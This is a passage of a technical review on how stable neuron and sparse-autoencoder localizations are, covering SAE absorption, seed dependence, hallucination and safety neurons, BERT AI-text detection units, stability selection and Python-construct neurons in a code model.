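Suppose 100 of 2,000 photographs show a dog, and a latent has a positive score on 95 of these and on 60 others. With ReLU, it misses 5 dogs and gives 60 false alarms, for a total of 65 errors. If TopK sets the score to zero on 10 of the 95 dog photographs and 45 of the 60 others, errors fall to 65 + 10 − 45 = 30. If it does so on 50 of the dog photographs and 5 of the others, they rise to 65 + 50 − 5 = 110.

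Which case occurs depends on where the other latents score highly. Latents for other things, such as wolves or foxes, tend to remove false positives, while latents for special cases of the concept, such as poodles, tend to remove true positives, which produces absorption. Zhang and colleagues examined a latent for words with "s" near the start in a TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents. It missed 682 tokens that start with "s", and 306 of them activated a latent for the fragment "st". In TopK SAEs, the main latent's score was usually positive on the tokens it missed, but other latents scored higher and filled the k places.

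They disagree with Chanin and colleagues about what absorption is, though. The "st" latent is also active on "estanding", which doesn't start with "s", so it isn't simply a special case of "starts with S". Nearly all the absorbing latents they found overlap with the main latent without lying inside it. They conclude that absorption can arise when people judge two of the model's own overlapping concepts by a human category. Under either explanation, a search for "starts with S" misses the same tokens.

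Removing false positives can also make a single latent look more selective than its own score would make it. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can't isolate a concept surrounded by others. For one such concept in artificial data, the best single ReLU latent had an F1 of 0.41, and requiring seven latents to be active together raised this to 0.89. For 12 of 15 real concepts (ten kinds of photographs and five review ratings in all), a single TopK latent did at least as well as any combination tested. But a TopK latent's boundary also depends on the scores of other latents, so a ranking that returns only that latent leaves out part of what makes it selective.

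### Different random seeds, different latents

The latents an SAE learns depend on its random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia-160m, using the same data in the same order. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder row and matching by decoder column gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

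SAEs trained with different seeds shared only 42% of their latents (a Jaccard overlap of 0.27). For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30% (a Jaccard overlap of 0.18). Chance overlap is close to zero, since two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never have a similarity of 0.7. The runs therefore have a lot in common, but most latents depend on the seed. Even across nine seeds, about 35% of one SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight SAEs.

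Some latents without a close partner are still interpretable. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a written explanation predicted its activations well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. A researcher using only the second SAE could have concluded that the model does not represent these abbreviations.

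Two runs can also divide the same information differently. Suppose a model represents something in a plane. One SAE might cover the plane with latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both can reconstruct every point in the plane, but the highest similarity between a latent in one and a latent in the other is cos 60°, or 0.5, so none of them counts as shared. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a similar pattern in artificial data, where SAEs recovered the right subspace but not the same latents within it. In real models, the latents that reappeared across seeds carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface forms.

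This softens the result of Paulo and Belrose, since a low share of common latents overstates how much the important content differs, but it doesn't make individual latents more reliable as locations. The typical error is a split localization, in which the search finds only one part of a concept that the SAE has divided among several latents. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE in which latent 7112 responds to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 to those starting with a capital "L". Keeping only the top latent captures half of "starts with L", and an SAE trained with another seed might divide the concept differently.

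Seeds also matter when comparing SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Similar latents in SAEs for neighbouring layers may therefore partly reflect the shared seed.

### The wrong sparsity level mixes concepts

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that there is a correct value for the number of latents active per input, known as L0, though researchers often treat it as a matter of preference. They created artificial data from five features, with an average of two present per input, and made the first feature tend to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started another SAE from this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature. In data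 where the first feature tended to be absent when the others were present, this component was negative.

In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, the SAE learned the correct latents when its L0 was set to 11. At 18, some latents mixed several features, but many were still correct. At 5, mixing affected every latent, because it improves reconstruction when too few latents can be active at once. The trained SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct latents at the same L0. A researcher who compared the two by reconstruction error, as is common, would reject the correct one.

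An SAE that is too sparse may locate a mixture of concepts instead of a single one. If photographs of dogs often show grass, for example, its dog latent may include part of the "grass" direction. The latent may still rank first for dogs, but ablating it would also remove some of the grass information, and the researcher could attribute the combined effect to dogs alone.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a check that needs no labels. They average the absolute similarity between all pairs of columns in W_d, which rises when many latents contain parts of the same feature. On the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B, the L0 that was best by this check coincided with the L0 at which probes using only a few latents were most accurate. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too few active latents, though this can't be confirmed against a true L0 because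 none is known for a real model.

Raising L0 reduces absorption, but Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with different seeds shared fewer latents when more latents were active. An SAE can therefore be more reproducible at a setting where its latents are more mixed, so agreement between seeds does not reliably indicate the right sparsity level. A larger SAE does not solve the problem either, because adding latents increased absorption and reduced the overlap between seeds.

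### The case for SAEs

The best argument for SAEs is that they can find concepts nobody thought to look for, because training them needs no labels. A probe can only find a concept that someone has already named. Zhang and colleagues looked at tokens on which pairs of latents are active together. In one pair, one latent responds to forms of "add" and the other to verbs used in sorting, and "add, insert, delete" describes their overlap with an F1 of 0.94. A simple description fitted 31% of such overlaps well. Others had no apparent meaning, even when the two latents were active together 18 times as often as expected.

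The same work shows why such descriptions need careful testing. A rule for the latent that best matched the letter "b" had an F1 of 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary. That latent also responds to "getBean" and "listBox". Across 36 SAEs, the best latent for a letter closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. A latent for "b near the start of a word" is a finding when the aim is to discover what the model represents, but using it to locate "starts with b" would be an error.

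Newer designs may reduce some of these faults. Zaigrajew and colleagues proposed the Matryoshka SAE, which trains with a range of k values at once and adds up the reconstruction errors. This should let a few latents capture broad concepts while others fill in the details. With 6,144 latents, one version left 0.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 17% for the TopK model with k = 64. But it had 140 matches that met all conditions, compared with 238 for the TopK model, and the team did not measure absorption or compare seeds. Lower reconstruction error alone is weak evidence of better latents, given what Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found.

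Some uses don't require a unique set of latents. Andrylie and colleagues adapted LAPE, the entropy score for language-specific neurons, to SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B and 15 languages. They selected latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the texts in one language, and less than half as often in any other. They identified the language of new texts by counting how many of the 540 selected latents were active for each language. This worked about as well as fastText, a standard tool for the task. Suppressing a language's latents also made the model worse at predicting text in that language, with relatively little effect on others.

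Another seed might have produced a different 540, but this would matter little if the new set identified languages equally well, which researchers can test on new texts. Paulo and Belrose likewise recommend treating an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations and not as a complete list of the model's features. A claim that a concept is located in particular latents needs more support, because the latents themselves are the result. The researcher would have to train SAEs with other seeds and sparsity levels and find latents that respond to the same inputs. Reading the network's own neurons avoids this step, since they don't depend on a second network's training.

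## Hallucination and safety neurons: do the same units come back?

A probe that selects a network's own neurons can also return different ones each time. This matters in safety research, where several groups claim to have found the few neurons behind an unwanted behaviour. For hallucination, in which a language model gives a plausible but false answer, *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict it.

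The H-Neurons paper sampled several answers to each trivia question in the TriviaQA dataset and labelled each answer correct or false. It measured how much every neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer, then trained a linear probe with an L1 penalty to recognize false answers from these contributions. The neurons with positive weights were called "H-Neurons". They made up 0.01% of the 348,160 neurons in Google's Gemma 3 4B, or about 35. A probe on these neurons classified 76.9% of TriviaQA answers correctly, compared with 62.0% for the same number of random neurons. Multiplying the H-Neurons' activations by up to three generally made the six tested models accept false premises and follow harmful instructions more often.

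None of this tells us whether a second search would find the same 35 neurons.

### Why a sparse probe picks one of two equal units

Suppose units A and B have identical activations, which rise when an answer is false, and the probe works best when their weights add up to 2. All pairs of weights with this total give the same predictions, so only the penalty distinguishes them.

| Weight of A | Weight of B | L1 penalty (sum of absolute weights) | L2 penalty (sum of squared weights) |
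|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The L2 penalty is lowest when the units share the weight equally, but the L1 penalty is the same in every row. In real data the two units differ slightly, so under the L1 penalty a few examples that A happens to fit better can give A all of the weight, and other examples may give it to B.

*Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) proves a version of this for the lasso, linear regression with an L1 penalty. If two variables are equally good, nearly noiseless copies of a hidden variable, the lasso tends to be equally likely to pick either one. It then adds a different, weaker variable before the second copy.

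If every selected unit had one such twin, two fits to independent data would share half of their units on average, a Jaccard overlap of about 0.33. With nine twins per unit, they would share a tenth, an overlap of about 0.05. In both cases, the two sets of units would predict equally well.

The choice isn't always random, though. If B's activations are always 20% larger than A's, B needs a weight of only 1.67 to contribute as much as A does with a weight of 2. The L1 penalty is therefore smaller for B, and the probe selects B in every run. The selection is then stable, but only because of the units' scale. Researchers can avoid this by rescaling all units to the same spread before they train the probe.

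### Five checks on the hallucination neurons

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They took 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (general web questions). Each model answered every question ten times, and the researchers kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong. They selected every neuron with a nonzero weight, which gave two to ten neurons per search. They then applied five diagnostics, which they propose as a minimum standard for claims of this kind.

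In the first diagnostic, the team looks for possible twins of the selected neurons. They calculate each selected neuron's correlation with every neuron outside the set and record the highest absolute value. They treat it as a warning if this value is above 0.7 for more than about 30% of the selected neurons.

The second repeats the whole selection on at least five bootstrap samples and averages the Jaccard overlap over all pairs of resulting sets. A mean below 0.7 is a warning that the selection depends on which questions are in the sample.

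The third check retrains the probe with an L2 penalty, takes as many top-ranked neurons as the L1 probe selected, and counts how many neurons are in both sets. An overlap below 50% counts as a warning. The table shows the results for Gemma.

| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected | 10 | 8 | 4 | |
| Neurons with an outside correlation above 0.7 | 7 | 8 | 4 | More than about 30% |
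| Mean overlap between bootstrap fits | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 | Below 0.7 |
| Neurons also at the top of the L2 ranking | 1 | 2 | 0 | Fewer than 50% |

All nine results are reasons for caution, but some are stronger evidence than others. A neuron that has a correlation of 0.7 with a selected neuron shares only 49% of its variance. It might not predict hallucinations at all if the shared variance is unrelated to whether the answer is false. A more direct test would replace each selected neuron with its correlated neuron and retrain the probe.

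The bootstrap limit of 0.7 is much stricter for small sets. Two sets of four neurons that differ in a single neuron have an overlap of 3/5, so any change puts them below the limit. Two sets of 100 could differ in 17 neurons and still pass. The value of 0.69 for BioASQ is therefore quite good for a set of eight.

We would expect L1 and L2 to agree this little if the neurons have twins. For example, when ten twins share a total weight of 2, the L2 probe gives each 0.2, so all ten rank below a less informative neuron with no twin and a weight of 0.5. This doesn't tell us which ranking is better. L1 and L2 probes also disagreed in BERT, where the two rankings shared about 39% of their top units, judging by Fan and colleagues' figures.

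In the fourth diagnostic, an intervention, the team multiplies the activations of the selected neurons by 0, 1 or 2 and measures how many questions the model answers correctly. They do the same with random neurons from the same layers. They compare the results for 0 and 1 using McNemar's test, which counts only the questions whose answers change between right and wrong. This diagnostic has no numerical warning level.

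Switching off the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, and MedGemma's on BioASQ from 48.6% to 47.7%. Both changes are statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons have a causal effect that random neurons don't reproduce. The evidence for this is weaker than the significant results suggest, because the test compares the intervention with no intervention, not with switching off random neurons. Switching off random neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy to 48.2%, a drop of 1.4 points compared with 2.4 for the selected neurons. It is also surprising that accuracy fell, since switching off neurons that cause false answers should raise it. One possible reason is that the team counted refusals as wrong answers, so a model that became more cautious would have scored lower.

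The fifth diagnostic runs the search separately on each data set and model, then measures the overlap between the resulting sets of neurons. A mean Jaccard overlap at or near zero is a warning sign. In Gemma, the TriviaQA and BioASQ sets shared four neurons (an overlap of 0.29), TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one (0.08), and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Gemma's TriviaQA set and MedGemma's BioASQ set shared three (0.23). Neuron 4146 in layer 16 appears in two of these overlaps and is the best candidate for a general hallucination neuron, but it has not yet been tested alone.

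They also calculate how likely random sets would be to share as many neurons. As in the worked calculation, a significant overlap can still be small. TriviaQA and NQ-Open share only one neuron, but this overlap is significant (p = 0.0001) because random sets of ten and four neurons from 348,160 would share about 0.0001 neurons on average.

Cavus and colleagues conclude that the search can detect hallucinations but does not locate them in a unique set of neurons. The evidence supports both parts of this conclusion. In Gemma, the probes reached an AUC of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open. A probe trained on NQ-Open also reached 0.81 on BioASQ, although separate searches on the two data sets selected no neuron in common. We would expect this if many neurons carried similar information and each search picked a few of them. The team describes its warning levels as empirical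 guidelines, and both models come from one family, so other models may give different results. It would be useful to compare these neurons with the 35 or so that Gao and colleagues selected in the same model.

### Safety neurons that mostly come back

In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond to harmful requests, then retrained only those neurons to make the model refuse such requests more reliably. For each prompt, they recorded each neuron's highest activation on any token. In each layer, they trained a linear probe on these values to tell harmful prompts from benign ones. They kept the neurons whose probe weight was positive and more than three standard deviations above the layer's mean weight.

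Behrouzi and colleagues repeated the search in ten text models. With different random seeds for training the probe, the sets of neurons had an average Jaccard overlap of 76.8%, ranging from 63.3% to 90.5%. With two collections of harmful prompts, the average was 90.2%. They attribute the differences between seeds mainly to neurons that are redundant or close to the cutoff.

A rough calculation shows that borderline neurons alone could explain the observed overlap. If the weights in a layer follow a bell curve, 28% of the neurons above 3 are below 3.1. Changes between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 would then lower the overlap to about 0.77, almost exactly the observed average. To confirm this explanation, the team would have to show that the neurons that dropped out had scores close to 3.

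Both tests are less demanding than a bootstrap. Changing the seed leaves the prompts the same, so it can't show how much the result depends on the data. The second test changes the harmful prompts but keeps the benign ones, which come from a collection of reasoning questions. Neurons that respond to everyday wording, which such questions may lack, could score highly with both sets of harmful prompts. The overlap would then be high even though these neurons have nothing to do with harm.

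The team also tried cutoffs of 2, 3 and 4. After retraining, jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's refusals) succeeded 0.5%, 1.1% and 3.7% of the time, respectively, compared with 44.5% before. If the neurons' scores followed a bell curve, a cutoff of 2 would keep about 17 times as many neurons as a cutoff of 3, and the two sets would have an overlap of only 0.06. Retraining works well with either set, so its success doesn't show which neurons carry the concept.

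### What could explain the different results

The selection rule is a likely cause. An L1 probe tends to keep only one of two twin neurons, and which one it keeps can change from run to run. Behrouzi and colleagues select neurons by applying a cutoff to the weights rather than relying on an L1 penalty. If their probe gives twins similar weights, the cutoff will usually keep both or drop both.

The concept may matter too. Telling a blunt harmful request from a reasoning question is probably easier than recognizing a false answer, and an easier concept should give clearer scores. The hallucination results fit this, though they cover only three data sets. The bootstrap overlap was highest on BioASQ, where the probe was also most accurate.

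The sets also differ greatly in size. Behrouzi and colleagues find roughly 700 safety neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, judging by the number of parameters they train when each neuron gets its own update, compared with at most ten hallucination neurons in Gemma. Replacing one neuron therefore changes the overlap much more in the hallucination study. However, a study of BERT shows that larger sets aren't always more stable.

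In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) looked for units that distinguish AI-written text from human-written text. Before their main experiment, they varied the strength of the L1 penalty and the number of texts, and repeated the selection 15 times at each setting. The table shows the mean Jaccard overlap for texts by GPT-2, an early language model, with the average number of selected units in brackets.

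| L1 penalty | 2,000 texts | 5,000 texts | 7,500 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.46 (20) | 0.58 (70) | 0.68 (103) |
| Half as strong | 0.39 (55) | 0.51 (131) | 0.66 (183) |
| A tenth as strong | 0.24 (204) | 0.36 (388) | 0.49 (505) |

The overlap ranges from 0.24 to 0.68, even though the model, the concept and the type of probe stay the same. For a given number of texts, weakening the penalty produces larger but less stable sets. Using more texts increases the overlap, partly because larger random draws from the pool of about 10,000 texts share more of them. Two draws of 7,500 share about three quarters of their texts, compared with a fifth for two draws of 2,000.

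Differences in the selection rule and the data could explain the whole gap between the hallucination and safety results, so those results don't show that safety is more localized than hallucination. To test that, researchers would have to search for both concepts in the same model, with the same selection rule and the same kind of resampling.

### A separate stable set for each text generator

In their main experiment, Blicharz and Grunwald used 3,750 AI texts and 3,750 human texts for each of six generators (GPT-2, GPT-4, MPT, Mistral, LLaMA and Cohere). They recorded the activations of 9,216 units across BERT's 12 layers, at the marker BERT places at the start of every text. They divided the texts into five parts, trained the L1 probe on a different four each time, and repeated this with three random seeds. A unit belongs to a generator's stable set if at least 12 of these 15 fits selected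 it.

The stable sets contain 45 to 62 units. For a single generator, the sets from different fits overlapped by 0.67 to 0.76 on average. This is a milder test than the bootstrap because any two fits share about 75% to 80% of their training texts, whereas a text in one bootstrap sample has only a 63% chance of being in another.

The stable sets overlap much less between generators. Their Jaccard overlap ranges from 0.00 to 0.24 and averages 0.073. The average is 24 times the chance overlap of about 0.003, but this ratio is high mainly because chance is so low, and two identical sets would score more than 300 times chance. The sets are still mostly different, with an average pair sharing about 7 of 55 units. Even the closest pair, Cohere with 62 units and Mistral with 45, has only 21 in common, where random sets would share 0.3. GPT-2 and GPT-4 share no units.

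The sets may differ partly because the generators were trained differently. Four of the generators had extra training to follow instructions, and their sets overlap with each other by 0.08 to 0.24. The sets for GPT-2 and MPT, which did not have this training, overlap by 0.12. Sets from different groups overlap by at most 0.05. Generators with similar training may leave similar traces in their texts, and the same BERT units may respond to those traces. Seventeen units belong to at least three of the six stable sets, and ten of these are in the last layer.

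Another reason is that many units carry the same information. When Blicharz and Grunwald set the selected units to their average activations, a probe that reads all 9,216 units lost at most 0.11 percentage points of accuracy for five of the six generators. They also selected units using several generator families, then tested a probe that reads only those units on a family they had left out. Its accuracy was 76% to 94%, compared with 89% to nearly 100% for a probe that reads all units. A set of units can therefore work on a new generator even if a separate search on that generator would have selected mostly different ones.

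They also compared the L1 selection with one based on each unit's own AUC. The overlap was only 0.05 to 0.19, so they concluded that the two methods select largely different units. For GPT-4, however, the L1 probe selected 74 units on average and the AUC rule 491, so the overlap could not exceed 0.15. The observed 0.127 means about 64 of the 74 units were also in the AUC selection. Their conclusion does hold for GPT-2, where each method selected about 85 units and only about 15 were in common.

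### Keeping the units that most refits select

The rule of 12 out of 15 resembles a general method from Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*. A researcher draws a random half of the data, runs the selection on it, and repeats this about 100 times. The final set contains the units that appear in at least a share π of the runs, usually between 0.6 and 0.9. Under certain assumptions, the expected number of irrelevant units V in the final set has an upper limit:

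$$E(V)\le\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}$$

Here p is the number of candidate units and q is the average number selected in one run.

*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) uses pairs of halves with no data in common, which makes it easier to see where the limit comes from. Suppose an irrelevant unit has probability q/p of being in the set from one half. Since the halves are independent, it has probability (q/p)² of being in both sets. To appear in 80% of all runs, it must be in both sets for at least 60% of the pairs, which is 2π − 1 with π = 0.8. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean a has probability at most a/b of reaching b, so the unit passes with probability at most (q/p)²/0.6. Summing over at most p irrelevant units gives the formula.

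With 9,216 candidates, 74 selected units per run and π = 0.8, the final set would contain on average at most 74²/(0.6 × 9,216), or 0.99, irrelevant units. This shows how strong the method can be, but the guarantee doesn't cover the BERT results, because those fits used overlapping subsets, each with four-fifths of the data, instead of random halves.

The formula assumes that the examples are independent draws from one source, that the selection is no worse than guessing, and that the irrelevant units are exchangeable. According to *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), exchangeability essentially means that these units all have the same probability of selection. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that this assumption is stronger than one would like, but they report that the limit held up well on real data. The assumption is hard to defend for neurons, because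 an irrelevant neuron that correlates with a relevant one will be selected in far more runs than a neuron that is almost never active.

Shah and Samworth derive a limit that doesn't need this assumption. Among units with a below-average selection probability, their version keeps at most a quarter as many as a single run does, given 1,000 candidates, 50 selected per run and π = 0.6. However, this limit applies to units that the procedure rarely selects, which are not necessarily the irrelevant ones.

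Twins cause the opposite problem. In the two-unit example, A and B each appear in about half of the runs, so a threshold of π = 0.6 excludes both, even though every run selected one of them. Faletto and Bien simulated ten near-copies of the most important variable, and many weaker variables appeared in more runs than the copies did. They propose grouping correlated variables and counting the runs that select at least one member of each group. For the hallucination neurons, the correlations from the first diagnostic could define these groups. The group counts would then show whether the same group comes back when the individual neuron doesn't.

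### Errors that every refit repeats

Resampling can't expose a bias that runs through all of the labels, as with the wolves labelled as dogs. The hallucination study may have such a bias. Cavus and colleagues count a refusal as a wrong answer, so a question that the model refuses all ten times is labelled "hallucinated", even though the model hasn't made anything up. If such refusals are common, a neuron that is active only when the model refuses could be selected in nearly all of the runs and pass stability selection. The limit on irrelevant units wouldn't help, because the neuron does predict the labels.

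New question sets labelled by the same rule might not expose the error either. A better check is to remove the refusals, rerun the search on the remaining questions, and see whether it selects the same neurons.

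## Python constructs in a code model: measuring the noise of a localization

The grammar of a programming language determines whether a word starts a loop, so researchers don't have to make a judgment call, as they do when deciding whether a refusal counts as a hallucination. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, a preprint from November 2026, Wilam used this to rank a code model's neurons without a probe, a labelling model or an SAE. The preprint is the most explicit attempt so far to measure how much a list of neurons changes when a researcher repeats the search with new inputs.

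The model is OpenCoder-1.5B, which has 24 layers of 6,144 neurons each, or 147,456 in all. The concepts are 188 Python constructs, such as the "for" loop and the function "len". Most results cover only 169 of them, because the first token of the other 19 varies too much between prompts for a fair comparison.

### From prompts to a score

A "for" loop repeats steps for each item in a collection, as in "for price in prices:". To find the neurons associated with the loop, Wilam used a program to generate three sets of prompts.

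The first set contains loops. The program starts from eight of 1,280 possible basic shapes, including a loop that counts through a range of numbers and one that stops early. Each shape appears in 90 prompts, which differ in vocabulary (such as finance or biology), in the amount of code before the loop, and in whether the loop is inside a function. The program samples variable names and other details at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files.

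The second set has the word "for" in other roles, such as in a comment, a piece of text, or a comprehension, which builds a list in a single line. A neuron that responds only to the word is about equally active in both sets, so subtracting its mean activation in one set from its mean in the other gives a value close to zero.

The third set is ordinary code, which shows how each neuron usually behaves. Because this depends on where in the code the neuron is read, Wilam distinguishes 20 kinds of position by combining four types of token with five parts of the prompt. For each neuron and each kind of position, ordinary code gives a mean μ₀ and a standard deviation σ₀. These turn an activation x into a standardized value z, and the score is a difference of means:

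$$z=\frac{x-\mu_0}{\sigma_0},\qquad \text{score}=\bar z_{\text{loop}}-\bar z_{\text{other}}$$

A score of 2 means that the neuron's response to loops is two of its standard deviations stronger than its response to the word in other roles. Unlike a t-statistic, the score doesn't grow with the number of prompts. The scores of all neurons form the construct's profile, and the cut keeps the highest 5%, or 7,373 neurons.

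### How well two draws agree

The program then wrote the prompts again with the same eight shapes but new names and surrounding code. For the "for" loop, the top-5% sets from the two draws shared 87% of their neurons (a Jaccard overlap of 0.77), while random sets would share 5% (0.026). So about 940 of the 7,373 neurons in the set changed when only surface details of the prompts differed.

Wilam uses the 87% as a ceiling for other comparisons. The sets for the loop and for "for" in comprehensions share 25% to 27% of their neurons, which is five times chance but less than a third of the ceiling, so the two roles have largely separate neurons. If two draws of the same prompts agreed on only 30%, an overlap of 25% would suggest that the two roles use mostly the same neurons.

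A version of the network with random weights provides a fairer comparison for the 87% than the 5% from random sets. In that network, the two draws shared 29% of their neurons for the "for" loop. The network has learned nothing about Python, so this overlap must come from the prompts and the network's structure.

The ceiling is also too high to reflect all the noise, because both draws use the same eight shapes. When Wilam used the difference between the draws to correct other measures of agreement, about 150 of 188 constructs scored above 1, which should be the maximum. The preprint therefore computes its confidence intervals by resampling the eight shapes, but even these intervals are too narrow for 33 constructs. A more demanding test would draw eight new shapes for the second set of prompts, which Wilam lists as not yet measured.

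### Tests with nothing to find

Two null tests check whether the procedure produces a profile from noise. One shuffles the labels, so each group is a random mixture of loops and other uses. The other splits prompts of one kind into two halves and compares them as if they were different kinds.

Wilam ran each test 20 times on 31 constructs and measured the size of each profile in layer 12 as the square root of the sum of its squared scores. The real profile was typically 10.7 times as large as the 95th percentile of the shuffled profiles and 12.8 times as large as the 95th percentile of the split halves. The lowest ratio for any construct was 6.0. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of the 95th percentile, but the ratios are so large that this hardly matters.

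However, any consistent difference between the two sets of prompts passes these tests, even one unrelated to loops. A companion paper, *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026), gives the example of the word "range", which occurs in loops such as "for x in range(3)" but not in the prompts where "for" has another role. Neurons for "range" can therefore enter the loop's set, so false localization can occur even without an encoder.

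Such differences also distorted an exploratory analysis in the companion paper. Neurons that left one construct's set during training seemed to start responding to other constructs that share a word with the first, 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as expected by chance. When Wilam excluded pairs in which the shared word appeared on only one side of the comparison, the ratio fell to between 0.65 and 0.86.

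The "for" loop is one of eight constructs for which the program failed to match the surrounding code. The plan allowed the two sets of prompts to differ by at most 15 percentage points in the share containing any other construct, but the largest difference was 23 points for the "for" loop and 68 for "if". Wilam could correct the mismatch for only two of the eight constructs. The correction changed the top-5% set of neurons for the "for" loop by no more than the noise, but the old and new sets for the "with" statement shared only 77% of their neurons.

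### The baseline and the mixture of prompts

The choice of baseline changes the list more than a second draw does. Suppose neuron A's activation is 1.0 higher on loops than on other uses of "for", and neuron B's is 0.8 higher. A's standard deviation is 0.4 among keywords but 2 over all positions, because it is sometimes very active at line breaks. B's is 0.5 for both.

| Baseline | Score of A | Score of B |
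|---|---|---|
| Keywords only | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| All positions together | 0.5 | 1.6 |

A ranks first with one baseline and B with the other. When Wilam replaced the 20 kinds of position with coarser divisions, the new sets shared a median of 73% to 87% of their neurons with the original ones, and this overlap was below the ceiling for 78 to 167 of the 169 constructs, depending on the division. One baseline shows what is unusual for a keyword and the other shows what is unusual for code in general. Neither is wrong, but a list of neurons means little unless the study names its baseline.

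The mixture of prompts matters too. Wilam measures the distance between two profiles as

$$d=\sqrt{2(1-\cos\theta)}$$

where cos θ is their cosine similarity, and calls the distance between the two draws a noise unit. The median similarity between draws is 0.986, which corresponds to a distance of 0.17. Giving different weights to details such as the surrounding code shifted the profile by a median of 2.34 noise units, and by less than one unit for only four of the 188 constructs. No mixture is clearly the right one. Wilam took the rates from public Python files because the developers of OpenCoder did not release its training data, which also covers 607 programming languages.

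Prompt length has a similar effect on some constructs. For "for", 49% of the neurons were sensitive to it. Part of this sensitivity comes from the baseline, because adding code before a loop moves the loop later in the prompt, where different values of μ₀ and σ₀ apply. When these values were held fixed, the share fell to 31%.

### Does the 5% cut matter?

The companion paper followed the 169 constructs through 35 checkpoints, from 4 billion to 2 trillion tokens of training. Wilam had predicted that most sets would eventually stop changing, but none did. By 84 billion tokens, the model had mostly finished learning to predict tokens that the grammar requires, yet only 14% of the neurons in a typical set at that point were still in it at the end of training.

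To test whether the cutoff was responsible, Wilam repeated the analysis with the top 1%, 2% and 5% of neurons and with all neurons scoring above one, two or three noise units. No construct's set of neurons settled at any of the six cutoffs. Over the 20,000 to 30,000 steps after the first checkpoint, the sets at each cutoff changed by 93% to 96% of the difference between the sets of two separate constructs. Later in training, the rates of change fell together at all six cutoffs.

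The cut therefore makes little difference to whether and how fast the sets change, but it still determines which neurons a researcher would name. The sets ranged from 744 to 14,424 neurons, so the smallest and largest can have a Jaccard overlap of at most 0.05. Han and colleagues found the same pattern in their tests of modularity, where the conclusion held at every cut but the lists of units changed.

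About a third of the neurons that left a set stayed in the top 10%, just below the cut. Noise between draws explains little of the change, though, because in 92.5% of departures the neuron's score fell by more than it had differed between the two draws. In 57% of departures, the neuron returned at a later checkpoint, compared with 17% for similar neurons that were outside the set at the same time.

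At first, twelve constructs seemed to settle at the same late checkpoint. This happened because sets of top-ranked units overlap more when the checkpoints are close together, and near the end of training only close checkpoints are left to compare. When Wilam changed the rule to require agreement at several distances between checkpoints, none of the twelve settling dates remained.

In Pythia-1b, by contrast, the 21 plural neurons that Yao and colleagues' rule kept late in training were all among the earlier 42. Wilam points out that a small set of neurons chosen by their effect on behaviour differs from thousands chosen by their response. The training runs differ too, and the finding about the cut comes from one run of one model. So far Wilam has only checked that a second model, Pythia-1.4B, reads 166 of the 188 constructs at consistent tokens. Nobody has replicated the noise measurements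 or the result on change over training.

### Removing the neurons

For 16 constructs, Wilam could test whether the model uses the named neurons, because the grammar restricts what comes next. For example, Python requires a colon after "for price in prices". Wilam set the top 5% of neurons to zero and measured the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token.

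At the end of training, removing these neurons raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than removing random sets of the same size, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.70. A difference of 0.40 nats means the correct token has about two thirds of the probability it has when random neurons are removed instead. Removing these neurons raised the loss more than the random average for 14 of the 16 constructs, but more than all 320 random sets for only eight. Early in training, at 4 billion tokens, the median difference was 0.06 nats.

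Ablation can't show which baseline is best. With a single baseline for all positions, the selected neurons raised the loss by 0.73 nats more than random ones, almost twice as much. Wilam attributes this to the coarse baseline selecting neurons with large activations at certain positions. Removing large activations raises the loss more whether or not they are related to the construct.

Comparison with random sets also doesn't show whether the damage is specific to the construct. The loop's neurons tend to be ones that appear in many constructs' sets, so removing them could make the model worse at predicting code in general. Removing the top 5% of neurons for a different construct would be a better control.

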